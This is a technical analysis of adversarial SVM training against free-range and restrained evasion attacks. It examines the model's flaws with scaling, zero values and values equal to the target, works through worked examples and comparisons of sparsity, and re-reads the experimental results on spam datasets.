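The relative gap r_ij compares a distance, which stays the same when a designer adds a constant to a feature, with the sizes of two values, which do not. The model's predictions therefore depend on where the feature's scale has its zero. Suppose the bank records each charge as its difference from an average of $500. The thief's charge becomes 3 and his target −3, although nothing about the theft has changed. With C_ξ = 1, shifting the scale has these effects:

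| Constant added | Malicious value | Target | Relative gap | Allowed fraction, C_δ = 1 | Allowed fraction, C_δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| −5 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| +10 | 18 | 12 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

At C_δ = 1, the same thief can move 40 percent of the way, not at all, or 80 percent of the way. Zhou and colleagues mention that values on opposite sides of zero cannot move when C_δ = 1, but they use this to illustrate the rule and do not discuss how it depends on the choice of scale. Neither an ordinary SVM nor the free-range version has this problem, because the constant b absorbs the shift and the valid range moves with the data. Changing the units, for example from dollars to cents, is harmless in the restrained model too, because it multiplies the top and bottom of r_ij by the same number.

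The problem matters in practice because designers often standardise features before training an SVM, by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Each feature then has an overall mean of zero. Since this is a weighted average of the two class means, those means must lie on opposite sides of zero wherever they differ. With the benign centroid as the target and C_δ = 1, a malicious value can move only if it is already on the same side of zero as the benign mean. This may be why, on a simulated data set with values on both sides of zero, AD-SVMs trained at C_δ = 1 were almost as accurate as an ordinary SVM, with virtually no difference between them, whatever the value of C_ξ.

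Setting C_δ = 0 and tuning C_ξ avoids the problem, because every feature can then move the same fraction of the way to its target. But the advice to keep one constant at 1 rules this out, except for the strongest attack, where C_δ = 0 and C_ξ = 1. Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2018) later used a uniform fraction in *Unsupervised Adversarial Anomaly Detection using One-Class Support Vector Machines*. They describe their attack as inspired by the restrained model, but they move each feature by (1 − s)(x^t_ij − x_ij), where s is a constant. This depends only on the difference between the two values, so shifting the scale has no effect. They used the attack to model poisoning of an anomaly detector's training data, not evasion.

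### Absent words

Zero values cause a further difficulty for word features, where zero means that a message does not contain the word. If exactly one of x_ij and x^t_ij is zero, the relative gap is 1 and the allowed fraction is C_ξ(1 − C_δ). At C_δ = 1 this fraction is zero, so the attacker cannot add new words to the message or remove words that the target lacks. Yet Zhou and colleagues introduce the problem with the example of adding innocent words to spam.

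More generally, C_δ = 1 makes the model's limits proportional to the current value, so a value of zero cannot change. With a positive target, a positive value can shrink by at most about 34 percent or grow to just under three times its size, however far away the target is.

The spam filter from the earlier sections shows the effect. It gives "prize" a weight of 2, "click" 1 and each of five office words −0.5, and the spam message scores 2. Suppose that no legitimate training message contains "prize", a quarter contain "click", and 40 percent contain each office word. The centroid then has values of 0, 0.25 and 0.4. With C_ξ = 1, the restrained attacker can lower the score as follows:

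| Word | In the message | In the target | Drop in score, C_δ = 1 | Drop in score, C_δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "click" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.525 |
| Five office words together | 0 each | 0.4 each | 0 | 0.5 |
| Worst-case score | | | 1.7 | −0.025 |

At C_δ = 1, the attacker can only weaken "click", which is part of the sales pitch he would rather keep. At C_δ = 0.5, the message barely gets through, but half of the drop comes from weakening "prize", also part of the pitch. The bound does not depend on how much a change hurts the spammer's message. The relative gap is the same whether a value rises from 2 to 8 or falls from 8 to 2, but adding office words does the message almost no harm, while removing the pitch defeats its purpose.

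The centroid creates another obstacle because pasting in an office word raises its feature from 0 to 1, past the target value of 0.4, so no choice of constants covers the original attack. A legitimate message with all five words would be a better target. Even then, the model allows the spammer to add whole words only if C_δ = 0 and C_ξ = 1 for those features. A designer who knows which words are easy to add can use these values for their features and choose stricter ones for the words in the pitch.

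If features record how often each word occurs, fractional values are more realistic, but zeros are still common. Zhou and colleagues fixed C_δ at 1 in their web-spam experiments, where the features are normalised counts of byte values. They therefore trained the AD-SVM in those experiments on the assumption that no spam page would acquire a byte value it did not already contain.

A designer could keep the idea behind C_δ without giving zero a special role by dividing the gap by the width of the feature's valid range instead of by |x_ij| + |x^t_ij|. On a range of 0 to 10, the thief's relative gap is still 0.6, and shifting the scale doesn't change it. An office word with a target of 0.4 has a relative gap of 0.4, so at C_δ = 1 the spammer can raise its value 60 percent of the way to the target.

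### Values equal to the target

The training program has a more serious flaw when a malicious value equals its target value. The difference x^t_ij − x_ij is then zero, and the bound becomes 0 ≤ 0·δ_ij ≤ 0. Every δ_ij satisfies this, so the attacker can move the feature without limit in either direction and, if w_j is not zero, make the loss infinite. The program's equality constraint likewise becomes (v_ij − u_ij)·0 = w_j, so w_j must be 0. A single malicious training point that matches its target on a feature therefore removes that feature from the classifier.

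The earlier condition, |δ_ij| ≤ |x^t_ij − x_ij|, would prevent this by making δ_ij zero. Zhou and colleagues state the condition when they introduce the attack but leave it out of the optimisation problem. The condition is redundant for every other value because the allowed fraction never exceeds 1, which may be why the omission is easy to miss. In their tutorial slides, *Adversarial Data Mining for Cyber Security*, Kantarcioglu and Xi rename the restrained model a "targeted attack" and also give the bound without the condition.

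Exact matches are rare for continuous measurements but common for words. In the example above, no legitimate training message contains "prize", so its target value is zero. Spam training messages that don't contain the word also have a value of zero, so the program as printed gives "prize" no weight, although the word appears only in spam. The relative gap is also undefined in this case, because the formula divides zero by zero.

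With random benign messages as targets, the loss would be much worse. Zhou and colleagues trained on about 90 spam e-mails at a time. For most words, at least one of these e-mails and its target would both lack the word, so the classifier would have to ignore nearly its entire vocabulary. They report that random targets gave results similar to the centroid's, so their code probably handled equal values differently from the printed program, but they do not say how.

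Moving the target slightly away from the malicious value is a poor fix because it can put the variables on very different scales, which can cause trouble for a solver. If the difference is one millionth, u_ij may have to be a million times the size of w_j, while e_ij is at most one trillionth. It is better to drop the equality constraint for each matching pair and set its u_ij to zero, which restores the missing condition exactly.

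The closed form leads to a program that needs no exceptions in its constraints. Write w as p − q, where neither vector has a negative entry, and set a_ij to zero for matching values:

minimise over p, q, b, ξ:  ½‖p − q‖² + C Σ_i ξ_i

subject to

- ξ_i ≥ 1 − [(p − q)·x_i + b] + Σ_j a_ij [p_j max(0, x_ij − x^t_ij) + q_j max(0, x^t_ij − x_ij)] for malicious points
- ξ_i ≥ 1 + (p − q)·x_i + b for benign points
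- p, q and ξ ≥ 0 in every entry.

The two maxima depend only on the training data, so the solver treats them as constants, and both are zero when the values match. Raising p_j and q_j together never helps the learner, as with u and v in the free-range dual. This program has n + 2d + 1 variables, as many as the compact free-range version.

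## How the attack model changes the boundary, the margin and false alarms

Both AD-SVMs replace each malicious training point with a box containing every point an attacker could turn it into. If a hyperplane can separate all these boxes from the benign points, training amounts to fitting an ordinary maximum-margin SVM to the enlarged data. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* similarly defines a "robust margin" as the margin of a dataset extended by every permitted alteration.

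### When one attack contains the other

The free-range attack includes every move of the restrained one if, in every feature, C_f times the distance to the edge of the range is at least a_ij times the distance to the target. The target is never farther away than the edge behind it, and a_ij never exceeds C_ξ, so any C_f at least as large as C_ξ is enough. At C_f = 1, the free-range attack contains every restrained attack. (This assumes that all values lie within their valid ranges.)

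The restrained attacker can rarely make every change available to the free-range attacker, because a free-range attacker can usually move a feature away from the target as well as toward it. The exceptions can occur when features are already at the edge of their range, such as words that a message does not contain. If the target value for a missing word is 0.4, a restrained attacker with C_δ = 0 and C_ξ = 1 can raise the word's value to 0.4, while a free-range attacker with C_f = 0.2 can only raise it to 0.2.

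Giving the attacker more possible moves never lowers the optimal value of the training objective. For any fixed boundary, the extra moves either raise the objective or leave it unchanged, so the minimum over all boundaries cannot fall. But a higher training objective does not imply lower accuracy on real inputs, because each objective is calculated for a different imagined attack.

### A penalty inside the hinge loss

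Both learners are ordinary SVMs with one added term. The loss of a malicious point becomes

max(0, 1 + P_i(w) − (w·x_i + b)),

where P_i(w) is the most that the attacker can lower the score. A malicious point therefore needs a score of 1 + P_i(w), instead of 1, to avoid a loss. Benign points keep the usual hinge loss. From the closed forms in the two preceding sections, the penalties are

- free-range: P_i(w) = C_f Σ_j |w_j| × (distance from x_ij to the edge of the range)
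- restrained: P_i(w) = Σ_j a_ij |w_j| × (distance from x_ij to the target), counting only features where moving toward the target lowers the score.

The relevant edge is the lower one for a positive weight and the upper one for a negative weight.

The free-range penalty is severe for features with wide ranges and little difference between the classes. If a malicious value is 6, a benign value is 4 and the range starts at 0, each unit of weight separates the two points by 2 but adds 6C_f to the penalty. With the benign point as target, the restrained penalty is at most 2 per unit of weight, so it never exceeds the separation the feature provides.

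However, the restrained penalty doesn't account for attacks that move a feature away from the target. Suppose a feature is already higher in a spam message than in the target, but the SVM gives it a negative weight because of its correlation with other features. Moving the feature toward the target would raise the message's score, so the penalty for this weight is zero. A real spammer could lower the score by raising the feature further.

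### Two features, two points

In an example with two features that each range from 0 to 10, a malicious point lies at (8, 6) and a benign point at (2, 4). The ordinary SVM places its boundary halfway between the points, at right angles to the line joining them. Its weights are in the ratio 6:2, the same as the differences between the points on the two features. The distance between the points is √40, or about 6.32.

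When the weights are positive, the free-range attacker moves the malicious point to (8 − 8C_f, 6 − 6C_f). The remaining differences between the classes are 6 − 8C_f in feature 1 and 2 − 6C_f in feature 2. At C_f = 0.25 they are 4 and 0.5, so the weight ratio is 8:1. The difference in feature 2 reaches zero at C_f = 1/3, and from there on the SVM gives this feature no weight. The difference in feature 1 reaches zero at C_f = 3/4, where the classifier starts giving every input the same output.

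For the restrained attack, let the target be the benign point and C_ξ = 1. The relative gaps are 6/10 and 2/10, so at C_δ = 1 the attacker can cover 40 percent of the distance in feature 1 and 80 percent in feature 2. The malicious point reaches (5.6, 4.4), which differs from the benign point by 3.6 and 0.4 and gives a weight ratio of 9:1. At C_δ = 0.5 it reaches (3.8, 4.2), and the differences shrink to 1.8 and 0.2, but the ratio is still 9:1.

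The ratio stays fixed because, with C_ξ = 1, the fraction of the distance that the attacker cannot cover is C_δ times the relative gap. The remaining difference in each feature therefore has size C_δ(x_ij − x^t_ij)²/(|x_ij| + |x^t_ij|), so changing C_δ scales every difference equally. The distance between the attacked point and the benign one is proportional to C_δ, falling from 3.62 at C_δ = 1 to 1.81 at C_δ = 0.5 and reaching zero only at C_δ = 0.

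The ratio can change when C_ξ is below 1. At C_δ = 1 and C_ξ = 0.5, for example, the differences are 4.8 and 1.2, a ratio of 4:1. The ratio also depends on where zero lies, because the restrained model does. Adding 10 to every value of feature 1 would change the ratio from 9:1 to 3:1 without changing the distances between the points.

### The expected gap and the margin

The expected gap between the classes is the distance that remains after the attack. In an ordinary SVM this equals the real gap, and the margin is half of it. In an AD-SVM the expected gap is smaller than the real one, because the malicious training point has not actually moved. The boundary lies halfway between the benign point and the position to which the attack would move the malicious point, so it is much closer to the benign point than to the real malicious one.

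The table gives the distances for the two-point example. The last column gives the share of benign inputs that would fall on the malicious side if they followed a bell curve centered on (2, 4) with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction.

| Training | Weight ratio | Expected gap | Benign point to boundary | Unaltered malicious point to boundary | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 3:1 | 6.32 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 0.08% |
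| Free-range, C_f = 0.25 | 8:1 | 4.03 | 2.02 | 4.19 | 2.2% |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | feature 1 only | 2.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 16% |
| Restrained, C_δ = 1 | 9:1 | 3.62 | 1.81 | 4.37 | 3.5% |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 9:1 | 1.81 | 0.91 | 5.28 | 18% |

(With C = 1, the soft-margin SVM gives these same boundaries, because it only starts to accept violations when the expected gap is below √2.)

The margin, measured to the nearest training point, falls from 3.16 to 0.91 by the last row. It shrinks almost entirely because the boundary changes position, not direction. The distance between the two real points, measured at right angles to the boundary, is 6.18 for both restrained classifiers, compared with 6.32 for the ordinary SVM. The length of w also has a different meaning in an AD-SVM, where 1/‖w‖ is half the expected gap. A long weight vector can therefore be a sign of a strong assumed attack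 instead of poorly separated data.

The table also shows that a restrained attack is not always milder than a free-range one. The weakest restrained attack at C_ξ = 1 leaves a smaller gap than the free-range attack at C_f = 0.25. The free-range attack needs C_f = 0.3 to contain that restrained attack, and its expected gap is then 3.61, nearly the same as the restrained attack's 3.62. Because equal values of C_f and C_δ do not represent equally strong attacks, a fair comparison of the two models has to match the attacks for strength.

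### How much a simple shift would achieve

An operator can get part of this protection without an AD-SVM by keeping an ordinary SVM's weights and raising b, which moves the boundary toward the benign data without tilting it.

In the example, this works almost as well against the restrained attack. At C_δ = 1, the ordinary weights leave a gap of 3.54 between the attacked point and the benign one, compared with 3.62 for the retrained weights. With the boundary in the middle of each gap, the false-alarm rates are 3.8 and 3.5 percent, respectively. Lowering C_δ from 1 to 0.5 shifts the restrained SVM's boundary without tilting it.

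The tilt is needed against strong free-range attacks. At C_f = 0.7, an attacker facing the ordinary weights moves the malicious point to (2.4, 1.8). With weights of 3 and 1, this point has a weighted sum of 9, below the benign point's 10, so no value of b can separate them correctly. An SVM that uses only feature 1 still can, because the malicious value is 2.4 and the benign value is 2. The ordinary weights fail from C_f = 2/3 onward, and the free-range SVM fails from 3/4.

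Two points cannot show how often this matters in practice. The tilt should be more valuable when some features are much harder to change than others, because an AD-SVM can then rely on the harder ones. An ordinary SVM with an adjusted threshold would be a useful baseline for measuring this benefit. Zhou and colleagues instead compared their AD-SVMs with a standard SVM and a one-class SVM, which learns from a single class, so their accuracy figures do not separate the effect of the tilt from that of the shift.

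### What a conservative classifier costs

A conservative classifier has a boundary close to the benign data. Under the attack model, disguised attacks fall between the ordinary SVM's boundary and this closer one, but unusual legitimate inputs fall there too. In the example, the ordinary SVM classifies an input at (4.5, 4) as benign, while all four AD-SVMs in the table classify it as malicious.

Kantarcioglu and Xi illustrate the trade-off with simulated two-feature data. Before any attack, the standard SVM missed a few malicious points and classified most benign ones correctly, while the adversarial SVM blocked most malicious points and misclassified a few benign ones. After the attack, the standard SVM let many malicious points through, while the adversarial SVM still blocked most of them. They conclude that boundaries should be close to the good class "but not too close". In their survey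 with Zhou, they recommend a conservative strategy where risks are high, and suggest choosing the degree of caution by how well the classifier performs once both sides have settled on their best strategies.

The AD-SVM's training objective treats every malicious training point as if the attacker behind it will use the full permitted attack, and it weights hinge loss equally on benign and malicious points. If only a few attackers adapt, or if a false alarm does more harm than a missed attack, the resulting boundary is too close to the benign data. The problem is worse where attacks are rare, because most alarms can then be false even at a low false-alarm rate.

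Assuming a stronger attacker does not always produce more false alarms. If most training points are benign, an extremely pessimistic assumption can make the SVM collapse to a constant that labels everything benign, so it raises no false alarms but also catches no attacks.

The word "conservative" means different things for attacks and classifiers. Zhou and colleagues describe the restrained attack as "a more conservative attack model", meaning that the attacker does less. A classifier trained against a milder attack is usually less conservative.

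### Shared budgets and separate limits

As the first section explained, an ordinary SVM already protects against a disturbance whose total size is limited across the training set. The proof by Xu and colleagues shows why the AD-SVMs' separate limits are more cautious. When the classes overlap, every hyperplane misclassifies at least one training point. That point's hinge loss rises by exactly as much as the attack worsens its score, so an adversary who uses the whole budget c on it can add c‖w‖ to the total loss. Splitting the budget among several points adds no more, because moving a point by a distance s raises its loss by at most s‖w‖. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary loss plus a single penalty, c‖w‖, outside the sum.

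With separate limits, the hinge loss of every malicious point includes the penalty. Suppose there are 200 such points and an attacker can lower the score of each by 0.5. The total loss can rise by as much as 100. It rises by less if some points have scores above 1, because lowering a score adds no loss until the score falls below 1. If the attackers instead share a budget just large enough to lower one score by 0.5, the total rises by only 0.5.

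The difference grows with the amount of data. Averaged over the training set, the shared penalty is c‖w‖ divided by the number of points, which approaches zero as the set grows, while the average penalty under separate limits does not shrink. Separate limits are too pessimistic for random errors, because errors in different measurements rarely all push in the most harmful direction. They are more realistic for spam, because spammers do alter every message. Xu and colleagues note that when disturbances are neutral, like noise, a regularised SVM often outperforms one trained against separate limits.

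The theorem also requires the permitted disturbances to be symmetric, meaning that the worst push in one direction is as strong as the worst push in the opposite direction. The restrained attack moves points only toward the target, and the free-range attack is symmetric only for points in the middle of the box. Neither attack reduces to an ordinary penalty on ‖w‖.

AD-SVMs also keep the term ½‖w‖². If the classes overlap after the assumed attack, the same argument applies to the attacked data, and this term represents an additional disturbance shared among all points, including benign ones. An AD-SVM therefore protects against deliberate changes to each malicious point and, like an ordinary SVM, against a limited amount of general noise.

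### Sparse weights or even weights

The form of the attacker's limit also affects how the SVM distributes weight among the features. As in the ℓ∞-robust SVM described earlier, an attacker who can change each feature by up to c lowers the score by c times the sum of the absolute weights. Penalising this sum, the ℓ1 norm, tends to produce sparse weights, many of them exactly zero. If the attacker has a total of c to divide among the features, he puts it all on the feature with the largest absolute weight. The score then drops by c times that absolute weight, which is the ℓ∞ norm, and penalising this norm favours weights of similar magnitude.

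Both 2012 attack models limit the change to each feature separately, so training against them tends to produce sparse weights. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) measures the evenness of the weights as the sum of their absolute values divided by the number of features times the largest absolute value. With two features, evenness ranges from 0.5 to 1. In the two-point example, it is 0.67 for the ordinary SVM, 0.56 for the restrained SVM, and 0.5 for the free-range SVM once it drops feature 2.

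Recent theory supports the link between separate limits and sparsity. For a small dataset in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, the ordinary maximum-margin direction weights the two features 2:1, while the robust direction ignores the second feature. In *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026) proved that training a network with one hidden layer approaches an optimal classifier that also minimises a penalty. The result holds in the limit of large networks, abundant data and small attacks. For a linear classifier, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm of the weights plus a multiple of their Euclidean length.

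Whether sparsity helps also depends on the data. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024) found that an ℓ1 penalty protected better against this kind of attack than the ordinary squared-length penalty when data were scarce and attacks were strong. But *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) showed that ℓ1 is not always best, because the best penalty also depends on how many features determine the class. If the evidence is spread over hundreds of words, forcing most weights to zero discards useful information.

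Sparse weights are dangerous when the attacker can make only a few changes but can choose them freely. Demontis, Russu and colleagues simulated such attacks on a spam filter with 200 word features and a malicious PDF detector with 114 keyword counts. The SVM with an ℓ∞ penalty lost performance most slowly as the number of changes increased. A mixture of the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ penalties gave reasonable security with many more zero weights.

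Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, added upper and lower bounds on every weight of an ordinary SVM that detected Android malware using 10,000 features. They then simulated an attacker who knew the classifier and changed the most useful features first. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, two changes cut the ordinary SVM's detection rate to 60 percent. It took fifteen changes to cut the bounded SVM's rate that far, and the bounded SVM detected only slightly less malware when there was no attack.

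Later results on web attacks are less consistent. Floris, Scano and colleagues (*ModSec-AdvLearn*, 2023) trained classifiers to detect SQL injection, in which an attacker hides database commands in the text sent to a website. Each feature recorded whether one of 62 existing detection rules fired. An automated tool then rewrote the malicious commands to avoid detection while preserving what they did. The detection rates below are for all 62 rules at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent.

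| Classifier | First dataset, no attack | First dataset, attacked | Second dataset, no attack | Second dataset, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 99.4% | 70.7% | 86.8% | 63.0% |
| SVM with ℓ1 penalty | 99.4% | 69.9% | 86.8% | 64.0% |
| SVM with bounded weights | 99.5% | 98.3% | 82.6% | 58.7% |

Evenly spread weights helped a lot on the first dataset and did slight harm on the second. A likely reason is that real rewrites do not match the assumed attack. Floris and colleagues point out that an attacker may be unable to switch individual rules on and off, and that a change meant to avoid one rule can trigger another. On the second dataset, adding realistic rewritten commands to the training data helped more than the choice of penalty, and all three classifiers then detected between 81 and 83 percent of the attacks.

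A spammer who adds a few innocent words to a message resembles the attacker with a limited number of changes, against whom even weights work best. The AD-SVMs are instead trained against changes to every feature at once. A designer could combine the two limits by letting the attacker use the free-range or restrained moves on at most K features of each message. The penalty would then be the sum of the K largest terms in P_i(w), and would still be convex. With K = 1, the penalty depends only on the most damaging feature and favours more even weights, and with K equal to the number of features, it is the 2012 penalty.

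## Results on simulated data, e-mail spam and web spam

Zhou and colleagues tested their AD-SVMs on two simulated datasets and two collections of real spam. They trained every classifier on unaltered data, then altered the malicious points in the test data and measured accuracy, the share of all test points that a classifier labels correctly.

### The simulated attack

For each malicious test point x_i, Zhou and colleagues picked a benign test point x⁻_i at random and moved the malicious point part of the way toward it:

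δ_i = f_attack (x⁻_i − x_i).

The experiments used five values of f_attack: 0 (no attack), 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1. Every feature moves the same fraction of the distance, regardless of the classifier's weights.

With a linear classifier, the altered point's score is a weighted average of the two original scores, with weight 1 − f_attack on the malicious point and f_attack on the benign point. In the spam filter from the earlier sections, the original spam message scores 2. A legitimate message with "click" and two office words scores 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the test pairs these two messages, the altered spam scores 0.5 at f_attack = 0.5, so the filter blocks it. At f_attack = 0.7, it scores −0.1 and gets through.

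Zhou and colleagues compared the AD-SVMs with a standard SVM and a one-class SVM. They do not report the constant C for any of the SVMs, or whether they rescaled the features.

At f_attack = 1, each malicious point becomes an exact copy of a benign one, so no classifier can tell the classes apart. A classifier that flags a share p of benign points will also flag, on average, a share p of these copies. If s is the malicious share of the test data, its accuracy is

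s p + (1 − s)(1 − p).

When the classes are equal in size, this is 0.5 for every p. All the classifiers scored 0.500 at f_attack = 1 on both simulated datasets, as a perfect filter would have. It is also doubtful that such points should count as missed attacks. Kantarcioglu and Xi remark in their survey that malicious objects become harmless once the attacker makes them similar enough to legitimate ones.

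A classifier that scores 0.500 at every attack strength, including zero, has collapsed to a constant.

### Simulated data

Both simulated datasets have two features and bell-shaped classes. The classes lie far apart in the first dataset and overlap near the boundary in the second. The results are averages over 100 random runs. Zhou and colleagues ran the ordinary SVM twice, once alongside each AD-SVM, so some of its entries are ranges. These are the accuracies on the first dataset, by f_attack:

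| Training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 1.000 | 0.998–0.999 | 0.748–0.751 | 0.501–0.502 |
| One-class SVM | 1.000 | 0.873 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.887 | 0.512 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.641 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.996 | 0.930 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 | 0.882 | 0.886 | 0.890 | 0.891 |
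| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.9 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.856 | 0.505 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.7 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.975 | 0.567 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.758 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.3 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.954 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 0.878 | 0.876 | 0.878 | 0.878 |

Simple geometry explains most of these numbers. An ordinary SVM puts its boundary halfway between the classes, so an attack that covers half the distance between them moves the malicious points onto the boundary. About half of those points are then classified as benign, which gives an accuracy of 0.75. An SVM trained to expect an attack that covers a fraction a of the distance puts its boundary closer to the benign class, and should stay accurate until the real attack covers about (1 + a)/2 of it.

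In the restrained model with C_ξ = 1, the fraction a is 1 − C_δ wherever the malicious value and its target have opposite signs. This is probably the usual case, because the plots of this dataset are roughly centred on zero. The predicted breaking point is then 0.65 for C_δ = 0.7 and 0.85 for C_δ = 0.3. Consistent with this, at f_attack = 0.7 the classifier with C_δ = 0.7 has failed (0.567), while the one with C_δ = 0.3 still works (0.954).

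The steady value of about 0.88 at C_f = 0.7 and C_δ = 0.1 could mean that the classifier caught all the malicious points but flagged about 24 percent of benign ones in every run, or that it worked almost perfectly in 76 runs and collapsed in the other 24. The difference would matter to a designer, but Zhou and colleagues report only averages, without error bars.

On the second dataset, they set C_δ to 1 and varied C_ξ instead:

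| Training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.930–0.932 | 0.856–0.859 | 0.714–0.715 | 0.574–0.575 |
| One-class SVM | 0.933–0.936 | 0.758–0.772 | 0.605–0.611 | 0.525–0.527 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.928 | 0.884 | 0.771 | 0.609 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.859 | 0.848 | 0.807 | 0.687 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.654 | 0.649 | 0.658 | 0.638 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
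| Restrained, C_ξ from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.930–0.935 | 0.855–0.860 | 0.717–0.721 | 0.575–0.578 |

No restrained AD-SVM result differs from that of the ordinary SVM in the same set of runs by more than 0.007, and changing C_ξ ninefold has no visible effect. The free-range SVM with C_f = 0.1 beats every restrained SVM at all three attack strengths and is less than one percentage point worse on unaltered data. These results don't support Zhou and colleagues' conclusions that the restrained AD-SVM is again more robust than the free-range one and that it improves on the ordinary SVM, though less impressively than before.

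The cause may be that the restrained model does not let points cross zero when C_δ = 1, since the plots of this dataset are also roughly centred on zero. *Sparse Bayesian Adversarial Learning Using Relevance Vector Machine Ensembles*, a companion paper by Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Thuraisingham (2012), uses simulated classes with means at (−5, −6) and (5, 6), so the group used data of this kind more than once. On the first dataset, where C_δ was below 1 and points could cross zero, the restrained SVM did respond to its settings. Rerunning the second experiment with a smaller C_δ would test this explanation.

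### E-mail spam

Spambase contains 4,601 e-mails, each described by 57 features, and 39.4 percent of the e-mails are spam. Zhou and colleagues used half for testing and trained on a random 10 percent of the other half, or about 230 e-mails. They averaged their results over 10 random runs.

| Training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.881–0.884 | 0.809–0.812 | 0.742–0.761 | 0.680–0.686 | 0.586–0.591 |
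| One-class SVM | 0.695 | 0.686–0.687 | 0.667–0.676 | 0.653 | 0.572–0.574 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.882 | 0.852 | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.593 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.588 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.870 | 0.860 | 0.836 | 0.804 | 0.591 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 | 0.859 | 0.847 | 0.841 | 0.814 | 0.592 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.9 | 0.824 | 0.829 | 0.815 | 0.802 | 0.598 |
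| Restrained, C_δ = 0.9 | 0.874 | 0.821 | 0.766 | 0.720 | 0.579 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.7 | 0.888 | 0.860 | 0.821 | 0.776 | 0.581 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.860 | 0.849 | 0.804 | 0.586 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.3 | 0.867 | 0.855 | 0.845 | 0.809 | 0.590 |
| Restrained, C_δ = 0.1 | 0.836 | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.815 | 0.597 |

The e-mail spam results are the best evidence for AD-SVMs in the paper. At f_attack = 0.7, accuracy is about 0.68 for the ordinary SVM, 0.814 for the best free-range AD-SVM and 0.815 for the best restrained one. Moderate settings achieve most of this gain with little or no loss of accuracy on unaltered mail. Accuracy doesn't collapse even at C_f = 0.9, perhaps because some features are common in spam and almost absent from legitimate mail.

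The two runs of the ordinary SVM should differ only by chance, so their difference of 0.019 at f_attack = 0.5 gives a rough idea of the noise. Most of the gains over the ordinary SVM are several times larger than that, while the differences between the best free-range and best restrained results are all below 0.01.

All these classifiers have high error rates for Spambase. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, which distributes the dataset, gives a typical error rate of about 7 percent, compared with 12 percent for the ordinary SVM here. The small training sample is a likely cause. A filter trained on ten times as much mail might learn better features by itself, and Zhou and colleagues did not test whether the AD-SVMs would still perform better with that much data.

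### Web spam

The second real dataset, Webspam, has 350,000 web pages and 254 features. According to the LIBSVM data page at National Taiwan University, it comes from the Webb Spam Corpus. Webb, Caverlee and Pu (2006) built that corpus using a connection between e-mail spam and web spam, the practice of creating web pages to pollute search results. The benign pages came from random walks through the web starting at well-known sites. Zhou and colleagues trained on 2 percent of one half of the dataset (3,500 pages), tested on the other half and again averaged the results over 10 runs. They varied C_ξ and kept C_δ at 1.

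| Training | 0 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SVM | 0.871–0.874 | 0.769 | 0.644–0.659 | 0.512–0.534 | 0.427–0.428 |
| One-class SVM | 0.684–0.685 | 0.436–0.438 | 0.405–0.406 | 0.399 | 0.399–0.400 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.1 | 0.814 | 0.790 | 0.727 | 0.591 | 0.463 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.3 | 0.760 | 0.746 | 0.732 | 0.643 | 0.436 |
| Free-range, C_f = 0.5 | 0.684 | 0.649 | 0.617 | 0.658 | 0.572 |
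| Free-range, C_f = 0.7 or 0.9 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 | 0.606 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.1 | 0.873 | 0.822 | 0.699 | 0.552 | 0.435 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.3 | 0.870 | 0.837 | 0.748 | 0.597 | 0.444 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.5 | 0.855 | 0.833 | 0.772 | 0.641 | 0.454 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.7 | 0.841 | 0.820 | 0.773 | 0.663 | 0.467 |
| Restrained, C_ξ = 0.9 | 0.822 | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.671 | 0.478 |

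On web spam at f_attack = 0.5, restrained training with C_ξ = 0.5 raises accuracy from 0.659 to 0.772. The free-range SVM does worse on web spam than on e-mail. Even its mildest setting lowers accuracy on unaltered pages by about six percentage points. At C_f = 0.7 and above, its accuracy is 0.606 regardless of the attack, which indicates that it gives every page the same label.

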